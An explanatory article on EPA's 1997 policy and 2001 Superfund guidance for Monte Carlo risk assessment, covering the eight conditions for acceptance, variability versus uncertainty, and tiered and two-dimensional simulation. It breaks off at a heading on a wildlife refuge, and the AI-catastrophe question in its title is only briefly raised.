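# EPA's rules for Monte Carlo risk assessment, and whether estimates of AI catastrophe could meet them

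## What is a Monte Carlo risk assessment, and why did EPA write rules for it?

A Monte Carlo risk assessment estimates a risk by running one calculation thousands of times, each time with different plausible values for its inputs. It produces a range of risks and a probability for each part of the range, whereas an ordinary assessment produces a single number. Scientists, engineers and insurers had used the method for decades before the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a policy in 1997 on what such an assessment should contain. In 2001 the agency added a detailed process for hazardous waste sites.

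Those documents are one agency's answer to the general question of what standard a probability-based estimate of risk should meet before it guides policy. EPA was thinking of chemicals in soil and water, where some measurement is usually possible. It is much less clear whether an estimate can meet the same standard when none of its inputs comes from direct data, as is the case for estimates of the chance that AI systems will cause a catastrophe.

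Much of EPA's risk assessment practice developed in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, which Congress created in 1980. EPA studies a site, estimates the risk to people who live there or might later, and decides whether the site needs a cleanup and how thorough it should be. The agency can make the companies responsible for the pollution pay for the cleanup, so a risk estimate ten times lower can save them a great deal of money.

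### The calculation with single numbers

Suppose a chemical that may cause cancer has leaked into a well. The standard equations in EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001) combine into one:

**Risk = [C × IR × EF × ED / (BW × AT)] × slope factor**

| Term | Meaning | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | concentration of the chemical in the water | 0.005 mg per litre |
| IR | ingestion rate, the water a person drinks | 2 litres a day |
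| EF | exposure frequency | 350 days a year |
| ED | exposure duration | 30 years |
| BW | body weight | 70 kg |
| AT | averaging time, a 70-year life in days | 25,550 days |
| Slope factor | extra lifetime cancer risk per unit of daily dose | 0.1 per mg/kg-day |

The concentration and the slope factor are made up for illustration. The intake, frequency, duration and weight are the defaults EPA used in 2001. The numerator is 105 mg, the amount of the chemical this person swallows in thirty years. Dividing by body weight and by the days in a lifetime gives an average dose of about 0.00006 mg per kilogram per day. Multiplying that dose by the slope factor gives a probability of 0.0000059, so a person with exactly this exposure has about 6 extra chances in a million of getting cancer.

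This is a point estimate, which uses one value for each input and gives one value for the result. Two litres a day is a high intake and thirty years is a long time to stay at one address, though 70 kg is an average weight. EPA chose this combination to represent the *reasonable maximum exposure*, which it defines as the "highest exposure that is reasonably expected to occur at a site". This exposure is well above average but still within the range of possible exposures, and Superfund decisions are generally based on it.

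### The same calculation with distributions

Real residents drink different amounts and have different weights. A probabilistic risk assessment keeps the equation but replaces at least one of the single values with an input distribution, which gives the range of values the quantity can take and how likely each one is. In one EPA example, tap-water intake in the US population might follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of intake follows a bell curve and intake itself has a long tail to the right. With EPA's parameters (a log-mean of 6.86 and a log-standard deviation of 0.575, for intake in millilitres), about half the population drinks more than 1 litre a day and 10% drinks more than 2. In another EPA example, adult body weight might follow a normal distribution with a mean of 71.7 kg and a standard deviation of 15.9 kg.

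Combining such curves by algebra is usually too hard, so a computer does it by repeated sampling. It draws one intake and one body weight at random from their distributions, puts them into the equation and stores the answer. The first draw might be someone who drinks 2 litres and weighs 65 kg, whose risk in the well example is 6.3 in a million. The next might drink 1 litre and weigh 72 kg, for a risk of 2.9 in a million. After perhaps 10,000 draws, the stored answers form a distribution of risk. EPA suggests picturing each draw as one individual and the whole set as a population, but warns that these virtual individuals do not correspond to actual residents.

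Analysts plot the results in two ways. The height of a density curve shows how likely values near each point are, and the area under the curve between two risks is the probability that a person's risk falls between them. This curve shows more clearly where most people are and how long the tail is. A cumulative curve rises from 0 to 1, and its height at any risk is the fraction of people at or below that risk. Readers can take percentiles directly from this curve. The 95th percentile, for example, is the risk at which the curve reaches 0.95, so 5% of people have a higher risk.

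When only intake and weight vary in the well example, the median risk is about 2.8 in a million and the 95th percentile is about 8 in a million. The point estimate of 6 in a million is near the 88th percentile, so roughly 12% of the simulated residents have a higher risk than the "reasonable maximum" person. This simulation assumes that every resident stays for thirty years. Someone who moves away after ten years has a third of the risk, so letting the duration vary as well would lower most of the distribution and put the point estimate at a higher percentile. How cautious the point estimate appears therefore depends on which inputs the analyst allows to vary.

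The calculation made two more simplifications. It drew intake and weight independently, although heavier people may well drink more, and that correlation would change the result. It also kept the slope factor fixed, which is EPA's practice for human health. The agency discourages analysts at individual sites from using distributions for toxicity, which it regards as a matter for national policy. A Superfund "distribution of risk" is therefore a distribution of exposure multiplied by a constant, and its width does not reflect uncertainty about how toxic the chemical is.

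### Variability and uncertainty

Both distributions above describe variability, meaning real differences, such as in how much water people drink. More study can describe these differences better but cannot remove them. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge. We do not know exactly how much people's water intake varies, perhaps because the survey was small or covered people unlike the residents near this well. More data can reduce this uncertainty.

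EPA distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Analysts may be unsure of a number (such as the mean intake), of the model (whether the equation omits something important) or of the scenario (whether people are also exposed in a way that nobody has considered). Random sampling handles uncertainty about numbers fairly naturally, but it doesn't account for a missing exposure route unless an analyst adds one.

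People confuse variability and uncertainty because the same data can produce a distribution for either. A survey of how long workers spend indoors gives a distribution of times across workers, which is variability. It also gives a distribution for the true average time, which is uncertain because the survey reached only some of the workers. If an analyst mixes the two in one curve, nobody can tell whether its 95th percentile represents a heavily exposed person or the possibility that the analyst has misjudged everyone's exposure. A risk manager, the official who decides what to do about the risk, might protect the exposed group in the first case and pay for better data in the second.

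An assessor who keeps variability and uncertainty separate can make more useful statements about risk. In EPA's example, the best estimate is that 10% of the exposed population has a risk above 1 in a million, but the assessor can be 95% sure only that the share is no more than 20%. The 10% comes from variability, and the gap between 10% and 20% comes from uncertainty about that variability.

### Why multiplied high-end values mislead

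The default resident combines a high intake with a long stay, and few real residents are extreme in both. Each additional cautious value makes the combination more extreme. Suppose an estimate multiplies three independent lognormal inputs with equal spread, using the 95th percentile of each. The chance that one person is at or above all three values is 0.05 cubed, or 1 in 8,000, and the estimate lies at about the 99.8th percentile of the product's distribution. How far it exceeds the true 95th percentile depends on the spread of the inputs. If each input varies as much as tap-water intake does in EPA's example, the estimate is about 3.3 times the true 95th percentile. If each input has a log-standard deviation of 1, it is about 8 times. An analyst who works only with single values doesn't record the spreads, and so can't tell how large the overstatement is.

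EPA's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992), which the agency replaced in 2019, warned assessors not to set every factor to its maximum, because the result would almost always be "much too conservative", meaning that it would overstate risk by too much. The guidelines told them to mix high-end values with average ones instead, as the defaults do. This avoids the worst exaggeration, but assessors still don't know which percentile of the risk distribution the result represents. According to EPA, a point estimate of the reasonable maximum could be the 90th percentile, the 99.9th, or something else.

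The evidence from actual cases is mixed. Poulter (1998), a law professor with a doctorate in chemistry, reviewed the debate in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment*. She cites a comparison by the analysts David Burmaster and Robert Harris of two risk calculations for chloroform in soil. New Jersey's environmental agency used upper-bound values for three exposure factors and calculated a risk of 8.3 in a million. A Monte Carlo analysis put the 95th percentile at 0.95 in a million, almost nine times lower. She reports that in other cases the point estimate was at least a hundred times the 95th percentile.

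EPA's method did not wildly exaggerate the risk at a Superfund site in Region 3, the agency's mid-Atlantic region, where solvents and similar compounds had reached household wells. The point estimate of lifetime cancer risk there was 1.14 in a thousand. The regional office reports in EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments* that a simulation of 5,000 draws placed this estimate between the 95th and 99th percentiles, about where a protective estimate should be. The complaint about exaggeration was therefore true of some assessments and false of at least one, and nobody could tell which without running the distributions.

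Regulated companies had reason to want Monte Carlo analysis. According to Poulter, it let them avoid, or at least expose, the stacking of cautious assumptions, and a lower risk estimate can mean a cheaper cleanup where the estimate is used to set the cleanup standard. Price and Michaud (1993), in *New EPA Guidelines for Exposure Assessment*, told a paper-industry conference that the 1992 guidelines required more realistic estimates and encouraged Monte Carlo modelling. Their example was dioxin discharged into rivers and lakes.

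Staff at EPA's Region 3 also disliked point estimates, but for a different reason than industry's. EPA intends its estimates to err on the side of protecting the exposed public. But when a single estimate is close to the maximum acceptable risk, slightly different assumptions would have reversed the decision, so the analyst who chose the assumptions has in effect made the risk manager's choice.

The objections also had merit. A reader can roughly check a point estimate with a hand calculator, but not a simulation. Poulter expected the arguments over single values to shift to the shapes of the input distributions, and she worried most about the public. Companies can hire people to scrutinize a simulation, while community groups near a Superfund site could apply for technical assistance grants of up to $50,000. Because the method usually lowers the risk estimate, and the party paying for the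 cleanup often understands it best, it needs some rules about disclosure.

### The route to 1997

Monte Carlo analysis dates from 1946, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it at Los Alamos during early work on the hydrogen bomb. It came late to environmental assessment, mostly because computers were too slow. By 2001, a desktop computer could do in minutes what had taken days a few years earlier. As early as 1984, William Ruckelshaus, then EPA's administrator, called for distributions of estimates in place of "magic numbers". But in its 1991 Superfund guidance, EPA still said that quantitative analysis of uncertainty was usually neither practical nor necessary at a site, and that it could give people a false sense of certainty.

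EPA's 1992 exposure guidelines gave assessors two ways to handle an input with a range of values. They could pick single values from the range, or they could enter the whole distribution and use a tool such as Monte Carlo analysis. EPA called the second approach appropriate when the distributions are known and the variables are independent, but few real assessments fully meet both conditions.

Two years later, the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a study that Congress had requested, was much blunter. It found that EPA had made little progress since Ruckelshaus's speech. It reversed the agency's argument, saying that refusing to quantify uncertainty creates the false sense of certainty and that only analysis can correct it. It argued that managers are entitled to choose how cautious to be, but that they cannot tell how cautious they are being from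 a point estimate alone.

The National Research Council's committee also warned that averaging the results of rival models can be misleading. Suppose 3 of 30 mice develop tumours. The best estimate of the risk is 0.1, and sampling error could put the true figure anywhere from about zero to 0.2. Now suppose 200 of 1,000 mice develop tumours, so the risk to mice is almost exactly 0.2, but scientists are evenly split on whether the effect is relevant to humans at all. The average estimate for humans is again 0.1, and the range again runs from zero to 0.2, but now both groups of scientists reject 0.1 as the answer. The committee compared using this average to irrevocably deploying relief workers in Alabama because one model predicts that a storm will hit New Orleans and another predicts Tampa, with Alabama halfway between. It recommended that analysts report each model's results separately, alongside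 experts' weights for the models, and avoid combining them into one curve for decisions such as setting standards.

EPA's regional offices were meanwhile receiving simulations and had to decide what to do with them. Region 3 issued guidance in 1994 and Region 8 followed in 1995. Region 3 would accept Monte Carlo analysis only as an optional addition to the point estimate, and only if the analyst submitted a plan beforehand. EPA's regional staff gave four reasons for holding back:

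- The software of the day treated uncertainty as if it were variability.
- Analysts seldom had information on correlations between inputs, and ignoring them could bias the result.
- Short studies of large populations might not represent long exposures in small ones.
- The tails of the result, which matter most to a regulator, were very sensitive to the shapes of the input distributions.

Region 3 wanted inputs to come from peer-reviewed literature and site data wherever possible. It allowed professional judgment only as a last resort, and then only as a uniform or triangular distribution. A uniform distribution treats every value in a range as equally likely, while a triangular one requires only a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. These limits on judgment were stricter than what EPA adopted nationally three years later.

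Practitioners were writing their own rules. In *Principles of Good Practice for the Use of Monte Carlo Techniques*, Burmaster and Anderson (1994) proposed 14 principles for people who perform or review these assessments. They wanted assessments to be easier to understand and to separate assumptions from data explicitly. Burmaster was also one of the two analysts behind the chloroform comparison and a leading critic of stacked point estimates, which Monte Carlo methods were meant to replace. Congress added some pressure in 1995, when several bills would have made quantitative uncertainty analysis a compulsory part of federal rulemaking.

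In May 1996 EPA's Risk Assessment Forum, which develops common positions on risk assessment across the agency, brought together Monte Carlo specialists from inside and outside EPA. EPA's *Summary Report for the Workshop on Monte Carlo Analysis* (1996) describes the aim as developing principles for preparing and reviewing an analysis. A technical panel then turned the workshop's recommendations into the sixteen principles of EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis*, published in March 1997. EPA issued its policy that May, with eight conditions drawn from those principles. In Poulter's view, the conditions owed a good deal to Burmaster and Anderson. The policy accepts Monte Carlo analysis as a viable tool "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions".

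## What did EPA's 1997 policy require?

Fred Hansen, EPA's deputy administrator, told the agency's senior officials in *Use of Probabilistic Techniques (Including Monte Carlo Analysis) in Risk Assessment* (1997) that a probabilistic analysis must meet a baseline set of conditions before EPA would accept it for further review. He signed both this memo and the policy on 15 May 1997. In *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997), EPA promised that it would evaluate and use an assessment that met the conditions like any other, and would not reject it merely for using Monte Carlo methods.

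### The eight conditions

Each of the eight Conditions for Acceptance is only a few sentences long, and EPA lists the Guiding Principles behind each one.

| Condition | Subject | Guiding Principles listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Problem formulation | none |
| 2 | Reproducible methods | 4 (surrogate data), 5 (sampling), 6 (expert judgment), 11 (describing the model) |
| 3 | Sensitivity results | 1 (preliminary sensitivity analysis), 2 (using distributions only where they matter) |
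| 4 | Dependence | 1, and 14 (discussing dependence) |
| 5 | Input and output distributions | 3 (choosing from data), 7 and 8 (variability and uncertainty), 10 (limits of the analysis), 12 and 13 (documentation) |
| 6 | Numerical stability | 9 (testing stability) |
| 7 | Comparison with point estimates | 15 (calculating point estimates) |
| 8 | Alignment with toxicity values | none |

Condition 1 calls for an opening section on the assessment's purpose and scope, the questions it addresses and its endpoints, meaning the outcomes it estimates (such as lifetime cancer risk). This is meant to keep analysts from answering the wrong question with a sound calculation. Poulter gives an example from the Clean Air Act, under which EPA assesses the risk to the most exposed individual near a source of hazardous air pollutants. If EPA defines that individual as someone who lives next to the plant for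 a whole lifetime, an analyst who enters a distribution of how long people stay at one address has not calculated that individual's risk. The opening section must also discuss any highly exposed or susceptible groups "evaluated", such as children. Read literally, this does not require analysts to discuss groups they did not evaluate.

Condition 2 requires the analyst to provide everything an outsider would need to reproduce the result: the models, the data, the names of the software and every assumption with a significant effect. Readers must be able to find all this easily in the report, along with a discussion of how well the data represent the population under study. Principle 11 adds that the report should show every formula and define every term.

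Poulter cites disputes over federal oil and gas leases, in which officials used Monte Carlo models to estimate a lease's market value and rejected bids based on those estimates. The Interior Department's appeals board generally upheld the rejections when officials had disclosed their inputs and assumptions, but in 1983 it overturned one that rested on an unexplained reference to a simulation. EPA's stated aims for its own science now go a little further than Condition 2, which doesn't mention code. According to EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), the agency strives to provide data and code so that the public can reproduce a result and try out other assumptions.

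Condition 3 requires the analyst to report which inputs and assumptions most affect the result. EPA wanted a first round of tests before the full simulation, so that analysts could use distributions only for the inputs and exposure pathways that matter. This saves work, but dropping a pathway too early leaves it out of the result, and readers may mistake an input fixed at one value for a true constant. In Principle 1, EPA therefore tells analysts to name whatever they left out of the probabilistic treatment, explain why, and try other plausible models in case the result depends on the structure of the equation.

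Condition 4 requires the analyst to discuss whether there are moderate to strong dependencies between inputs, account for them in the analysis and report their effect on the output. Under Principle 14, if nobody has the data to measure a suspected dependency, the analyst should try several assumed strengths and report the result for each. A simulation that ignores dependencies can combine conditions that no real place has. Poulter describes Mark Shere's critique of a landfill simulation that EPA had run. Shere concluded that it had combined the soil of Phoenix, the rainfall of Seattle and the population density of Newark. EPA had earlier told a commenter that its model checked for impossible combinations.

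Condition 5 is the most laborious. For every input and output distribution, the report must include a table and graphs that mark points of interest such as the mean, median or 95th percentile. The analyst must also justify the choice of each input distribution, so that readers know where its shape came from, and say where possible whether it represents variability or uncertainty.

According to EPA, statistical tests of fit are not enough to judge whether a curve fits the data. With a small sample, they detect only large differences between the data and the curve, and with a large sample, they may reject a curve over differences too small to matter. According to Principle 8, standard data analysis also tends to understate uncertainty, because it considers only random error within the data set, and to overstate variability, because it counts measurement errors as real differences between people.

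Condition 6 concerns whether the middle and upper tail of the output would stay about the same if the analyst ran the simulation again. With 1,000 draws, only ten lie above the 99th percentile, so a second run could change that percentile noticeably. Under Principle 9, analysts should use more draws than they think necessary, repeat the simulation with different random numbers, and record the seeds, the starting values from which the computer generates those numbers. A stable tail shows only that the simulation used enough draws, and it may still be wrong because analysts usually know least about the tails of their inputs.

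Under Condition 7, the analyst must also report the ordinary point estimate "if possible", and under Principle 15 the analyst should show where it falls on the Monte Carlo distribution. This lets readers compare the new result with past assessments and gives them a number tied to a scenario they can picture. But the comparison is easy to get wrong if the two estimates use different data. In the well example, the point estimate was about 6 in a million and the 95th percentile about 8 in a million. If the analyst had also switched to newer water samples for the simulation, with 40% less of the chemical, the 95th percentile would have fallen to just under 5 in a million. The old point estimate would then have looked extreme, although it was no more cautious than before. The policy therefore requires analysts to explain any differences in data, assumptions and models.

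EPA goes further in Principle 15 and says that a major gap between the two results usually means the data or methods changed fundamentally. That seems too strong, because combining several high-end values can produce a large gap even when both calculations use the same data.

Condition 8 deals with exposure assumptions built into toxicity values. For example, a toxicity value may give the cancer risk for each microgram of a chemical per litre of drinking water. That value already assumes how much water a person drinks and how much they weigh, perhaps 2 litres a day and 70 kg. An analyst who then applies distributions of intake and weight counts both factors twice.

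This check may become harder. Many of EPA's toxicity values come from a central programme, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). In *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, EPA's current deputy administrator, Fotouhi (2026), assigned the development of future values to the offices that write each type of regulation, and told users of existing IRIS values to make sure each one suits their purpose. Analysts may therefore come across values from several offices, each with its own built-in assumptions.

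### Expert judgment and missing uncertainties

In Principle 6, EPA notes that every exposure assessment uses some expert judgment and gives analysts two ways to include it in a probabilistic assessment. They can turn the judgment into an input distribution, or use it to pick several plausible scenarios and analyse each one separately. In both cases the analyst "should be very explicit about its use".

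EPA thought distributions based wholly or mainly on judgment could be useful. They can show how much anyone knows about an input, and in a sensitivity analysis they can help identify where better data would be worth having. But they reflect the opinions of particular people and may be considerably biased. Unless the analyst documents where they came from, readers may also mistake them for distributions based on hard data, because the simulation samples both kinds in the same way and they look alike on a graph. When judgment-based distributions appreciably affect the outcome, EPA called it "critical to highlight this in the uncertainty characterization", the part of the assessment that describes how uncertain the result is.

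A footnote defines an expert, using a 1996 text from the radiation-protection body NCRP. Experts must have superior knowledge of the field through training and experience, access to the relevant information, and the ability to use it well. Either their peers or the people running the study must also recognise them as qualified to judge at the level of detail required. The definition doesn't require experts to have a record of accurate judgments, and it allows a study team to certify its own experts.

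These demands are in the principles, and none of the eight conditions mentions expert judgment. Principle 6 is connected to the conditions only through Condition 2, which requires analysts to document all assumptions that significantly affect the results. An analyst could arguably meet that requirement by listing a judgment-based distribution in a table of assumptions, without telling the reader that the answer depends on it. A strict reviewer could reply that the policy refers to the principles for a fuller explanation of each condition, so Condition 2 also requires the highlighting. Both readings are plausible, but the second is closer to EPA's purpose, because a reader who overlooks the table makes the mistake that EPA was worried about.

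Under Principle 10, EPA asks the analyst to look for the full range of types of uncertainty in the models and data, and to say clearly which ones the analysis tries to represent and which it does not. EPA accepts that nobody can characterize every uncertainty. The analyst may express uncertainties as numbers or descriptions. If there are no objective measures, ranking the sources of uncertainty by size may be acceptable.

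In the well example, the analyst would disclose that the simulation covered differences in water intake and body weight but left out uncertainty about the slope factor, changes in the concentration over thirty years, and the chance that people also inhale the chemical in the shower. A ranking of these omissions would show the risk manager which one the analyst considers the largest, but neither the ranking nor the risk curve would show whether it could change the risk by 10% or by a factor of a hundred.

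The link to the conditions is weak here too. EPA lists Principle 10 under Condition 5, which is about documenting the distributions an analyst used and doesn't cover missing uncertainties.

### What the policy leaves out

The policy is not law. EPA says that it neither creates nor changes legal rights or obligations, and that the agency decides how to conduct each risk assessment unless the law provides otherwise. Nobody can delay an EPA decision by complaining that staff applied the policy differently elsewhere. Yet Hansen's memo describes conditions that analysts must meet. In practice, those conditions matter only to the extent that EPA's reviewers are willing to send back reports that don't meet them. EPA still posts the policy, on a web page last updated in August 2025.

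The policy also describes a tiered approach, in which analysts start with simple calculations and move to complex ones, such as probabilistic analysis, only as the decision requires. If a simple method known to overstate exposure already puts the risk clearly below the level of concern, a simulation may add nothing.

The largest omission is dose-response, the relation between the amount of a chemical that people take in and the harm it does. EPA said that the policy, conditions and principles were not intended to apply to dose-response for human health until the agency had studied the matter further. Most earlier probabilistic work had dealt only with exposure, the other half of the risk calculation. The policy did cover dose-response in ecological assessments, so an analyst could submit a dose-response distribution under it for fish but not for people.

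The exclusion matters because uncertainty about toxicity can be far larger than uncertainty about exposure. Poulter cites a study by John Evans and colleagues that estimated the cancer risk from formaldehyde, including experts' doubts about which biological model is right. The 50th and 90th percentile estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 100 million, far more than any plausible variation in water intake or body weight.

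Toxicity values can also combine several cautious assumptions. Fotouhi cites EPA's March 2026 proposal to reconsider emission standards for plants that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide. According to that proposal, the choice of dose-response model and the use of an upper confidence limit could by themselves make the IRIS value for the gas up to five times stricter. An exposure simulation that met all eight conditions would still include this factor of up to five in every risk it calculated, and its percentiles would not show it.

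EPA later read the exclusion narrowly, writing in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014) that the policy "does not rule out" probabilistic analysis of health effects. This is consistent with the 1997 policy, in which EPA had declined to set conditions for such work but had not banned it. EPA also wrote in 2014 that it had begun to use probabilistic methods to describe health effects, but that there was little experience of using them for dose-response across a population. The subject was still under discussion in October 2024. EPA's *Advancing Quantitative Analysis in Human Health Assessments through Probabilistic Methods* describes a two-day workshop on how and when to move from single toxicity values to probabilistic ones.

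### Who decides whether the data are adequate?

The policy's proviso about "adequate supporting data and credible assumptions" matters because the eight conditions set no minimum standard for data. Condition 2 requires a discussion of how representative the data are, and an analyst can meet it by admitting that they are unrepresentative. An assessment could therefore satisfy every condition and still fail the proviso.

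The analyst judges adequacy first, and then EPA's staff do. Hansen made the head of each EPA office and region responsible for applying the policy there, so two regions could reach different conclusions about similar data.

Neither the policy nor the principles set a minimum sample size, give a figure for a "moderate" correlation, or limit how many inputs may come from judgment. For surrogate data, meaning data from a different place or population than the one at risk, EPA says there can be "no hard and fast rules". Instead, it asks whether the data are good enough to support a reliable estimate, in which direction they are probably biased, and whether the analyst can correct for that bias. The assessor also judges whether a fitted curve is acceptable.

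EPA later responded mostly with procedures. In its 2001 Superfund guidance, it repeated the proviso word for word, told companies to submit a workplan for review before beginning any probabilistic assessment, and gave reviewers a checklist. This at least means people argue about the data before anyone has seen the result, so it is harder to call data inadequate just because the result is unwelcome. EPA also says that all sixteen case studies in the 2014 paper went through internal and external peer review.

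Courts have occasionally considered the same questions. Two cases that Poulter cites suggest that judges will probably trust EPA on whether data are adequate and step in only when an assumption is plainly false. In a 1993 case, an industry group argued that EPA should have used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how fast chloroform breaks down in groundwater. EPA answered that it lacked the necessary data. The court appeared to accept this, but it rejected the group's argument because nobody had raised it during the rulemaking. A year later, the same court rejected EPA's risk estimate for selenium because the agency had assumed that children had daily contact with places such as highway medians.

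A vague standard lets analysts match the amount of data to the decision, whereas a fixed minimum would be too strict for a cheap cleanup and too lax for an expensive one. Poulter herself thought that overly specific rules, rigidly applied, could prevent analysts from fitting an assessment to the case. But with a vague standard, nobody can tell from the policy alone whether a given assessment is good enough.

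### Poulter's critique

Poulter, writing within months of the policy, saw real advantages in Monte Carlo methods but was concerned that they look purely technical and so can hide policy decisions. For example, an analyst can't use a simulation to decide whether a standard should protect a randomly chosen person or everyone except the most susceptible 5%, but has to assume an answer to build one. Condition 1 is a partial remedy because it requires the analyst to state the question, though not to say who chose it.

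Her objection to merging rival scientific models, which follows the National Research Council's, is harder to answer. Principle 1 tells analysts to test alternative models, but no condition or principle prohibits blending the results into one curve afterwards.

She also worried about cost, and about a public that could not follow the calculations. The tiered approach deals with much of the cost problem. EPA's record on public understanding is mixed. Condition 7 keeps a point estimate that a resident can roughly check by hand, and in 2001 EPA advised its staff to explain the method to the community and invite comments on the workplan. Principle 16 would help residents most. In it, EPA suggests a one-page summary for some readers, an executive summary for others and a full report for specialists, but it is the only one of the sixteen principles that EPA did not attach to any condition.

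Poulter, a lawyer, expected challenges in court because a distribution makes a risk look less certain than a single number does, and a judge might hold that against an expensive rule. In a 1983 precedent, a federal appeals court struck down a ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. The government had relied on one animal study as evidence that the foam caused cancer, and had estimated the risk at between zero and 51 in a million. The court said that a precise estimate requires precise data.

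Poulter's own article contains most of the reply to this. Courts usually defer to agencies on technical questions, and a fuller analysis often gives a decision a stronger scientific basis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had relied increasingly on probabilistic assessment since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and legal challenges to its methods had failed.

The commission's experience also suggests that these methods can serve groups other than industry. In a 1988 case, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, opposed a change to a nuclear plant's licence. The group relied on a probabilistic study that estimated a low risk of certain accidents but described the estimates as "quite uncertain". A federal appeals court ruled that the commission should have let the group take part in the proceedings.

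## When should a Superfund assessment go beyond single numbers?

EPA's 1997 policy told analysts to start with simple calculations and add complexity as a decision required, but it didn't explain how to tell when more complexity was needed. The 2001 Superfund guidance turns this advice into a three-tier procedure. Every site gets a point estimate. EPA recommends a simulation only where the result might help the risk manager decide what to do, and says some sites will never need one.

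| Tier | Calculation | Information on variability | Information on uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Point estimates for an average person and a highly exposed one | The gap between the two estimates | Little, beyond a cautious value for the average concentration |
| 2 | One-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis | A distribution of risk across people | How far the distribution moves when the analyst reruns it with other values |
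| 3 | Two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis and other advanced methods | A distribution of risk across people | A band around every percentile of the distribution |

The boundaries between the tiers are loose, so an analyst might use a mapping technique from the third tier to better estimate the soil concentration for a second-tier simulation. EPA cares more about people discussing each step and recording their reasons than about which tool they use at which stage.

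### The workplan

EPA's regional risk assessor and the project manager for the site should approve a workplan before a probabilistic assessment begins. EPA's regions generally "should not accept probabilistic analysis" without a workplan, whoever does the work. If the polluting company does it, EPA wants the legal order or settlement for the site to require the plan.

The plan summarises the point estimate and explains what a simulation would add. It also covers whether there are enough samples, where each input distribution will come from and which software the analyst will use, including its random number generator. EPA asks companies for their code or spreadsheets during the work so its staff can check the results.

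EPA's stated reason for the plan is the time and effort a simulation takes. With a plan, staff can check beforehand that the work will answer the manager's question. The plan is a weaker safeguard than it looks against judging the data by the result. The plan for a first simulation includes the point estimate, so the company already knows whether it needs a lower number. Moving to a higher tier requires a revised plan, but by the third tier everyone has seen the distribution from the second. EPA also has no obvious way to know whether a company ran a private simulation first and proposed a plan because it liked the answer.

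### The decision after each tier

After finishing a tier, the analyst takes the results to the risk manager, who decides whether they are good enough to act on. The manager considers cost, schedule, agency policy and local people's concerns along with the risk estimate.

The manager first compares the estimate with the level of concern. For cancer risk, the national regulation for Superfund cleanups sets a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If confidence in the estimate is high, the manager can decide on no further action when it is clearly below the range, or go straight to choosing a cleanup when it is clearly above. If the estimate is inside the range and confidence in it is low, it may not be enough for a decision. The manager can then have the analyst collect more data and repeat the same tier, or approve a more complex analysis if that could influence the decision.

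The risk from the well in the earlier example was about 6 in a million, which is inside the range. A manager there would want to know how many water samples the concentration was based on. But if the chemical exceeded a national drinking-water limit, that alone could justify a cleanup without a simulation.

Confidence in a point estimate is hard to judge. EPA concedes that such an estimate seldom comes with any quantitative measure of its uncertainty, and it sets no threshold for "high" confidence or for "clearly" above or below. The manager therefore has to judge confidence before deciding whether a probabilistic analysis is worthwhile, even though only that analysis could firmly support the judgment.

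After a second-tier simulation, the manager also asks where the point estimate falls on the distribution. EPA expects it to fall between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles. If it doesn't, the analyst should recheck the inputs to both the point estimate and the simulation. The usual reason for going on to the third tier is that two or more inputs are seriously uncertain.

### Keeping variability and uncertainty in separate loops

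A one-dimensional simulation of variability shows how risk differs between people, assuming that the input distributions are right. The analyst can rerun the simulation with different values to see what happens if those distributions are wrong.

In one of EPA's examples, people swallow contaminated soil. The simulation varies how many days a year and how many years they are exposed. Three studies give equally plausible figures for a high soil intake: 50, 100 and 200 mg a day. A site survey suggests the longest stay is 26 years, but data from elsewhere suggest it could be as much as 40. With both inputs at their lowest, the 95th percentile of risk is about 7 in a million, and with both at their highest it is about 35 in a million. Most of this fivefold gap comes from the soil intake, because risk is proportional to it and the highest figure is four times the lowest.

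Reruns like these are easy to explain, and EPA prefers them when only a few inputs are uncertain. They give outer limits, though, without saying how likely anything in between is. They also multiply quickly: five uncertain inputs with three possible values each would need 243 runs. A two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis handles all the uncertain inputs together, with one loop inside another:

1. Give each quantity that differs between people a distribution for variability. Give each uncertain feature of those distributions, such as a mean or a maximum, a separate distribution for uncertainty.
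2. In the outer loop, draw one value for every uncertain feature and hold those values fixed.
3. In the inner loop, draw 5,000 simulated people using the fixed values, calculate a risk for each and store the resulting distribution.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat until there are 1,000 stored distributions.
5. For any percentile of risk, put its 1,000 stored values in order. The middle of the list can serve as the best estimate, and leaving out the lowest 50 and the highest 50 gives a 90% range.

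Each pass through the outer loop uses one guess at the facts, and the inner loop simulates the population as it would be if that guess were right. The loop sizes here are EPA's, and they produce a total of 5 million simulated people.

This is how an assessor arrives at EPA's earlier statement about the share of people with a risk above 1 in a million. Each of the 1,000 distributions gives a figure for that share. If the middle figure is 10% and 950 of the figures are 20% or lower, the assessor can be 95% sure that the share is no more than 20%.

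The assessor can also fix the share of the population and estimate the corresponding risk. In EPA's example, the best estimate of the 90th percentile of risk is 1 in a million, and the assessor is 95% sure that the true value is no more than 2 in a million. EPA describes this as a limit on the risk of everyone in the top 10%, but that wording is too loose because some of those people may have risks far above the 90th percentile.

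For the soil example, EPA ran 250 outer loops of 2,000 people each. The middle estimate of the 95th percentile was 19 in a million, with a 90% range from 9 to 31. This is narrower than the 7 to 35 from the reruns, because the outer loop seldom draws an extreme value for both inputs at once. The manager can also use the range to judge whether the remaining uncertainty matters. It would matter a great deal if the level of concern were 20 in a million, which is inside the range, but not if it were 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000, which are outside it.

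The band covers only the uncertainties that the analyst put into the outer loop, and it depends on how the analyst links them. If the analyst draws the mean and the spread of a soil concentration independently, some passes will combine a high mean with a very small spread, which EPA warns may be unrealistic. Because some of these choices are judgments, EPA suggests calling the result a "credible interval" to distinguish it from a statistical confidence interval.

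### The wildlife refuge

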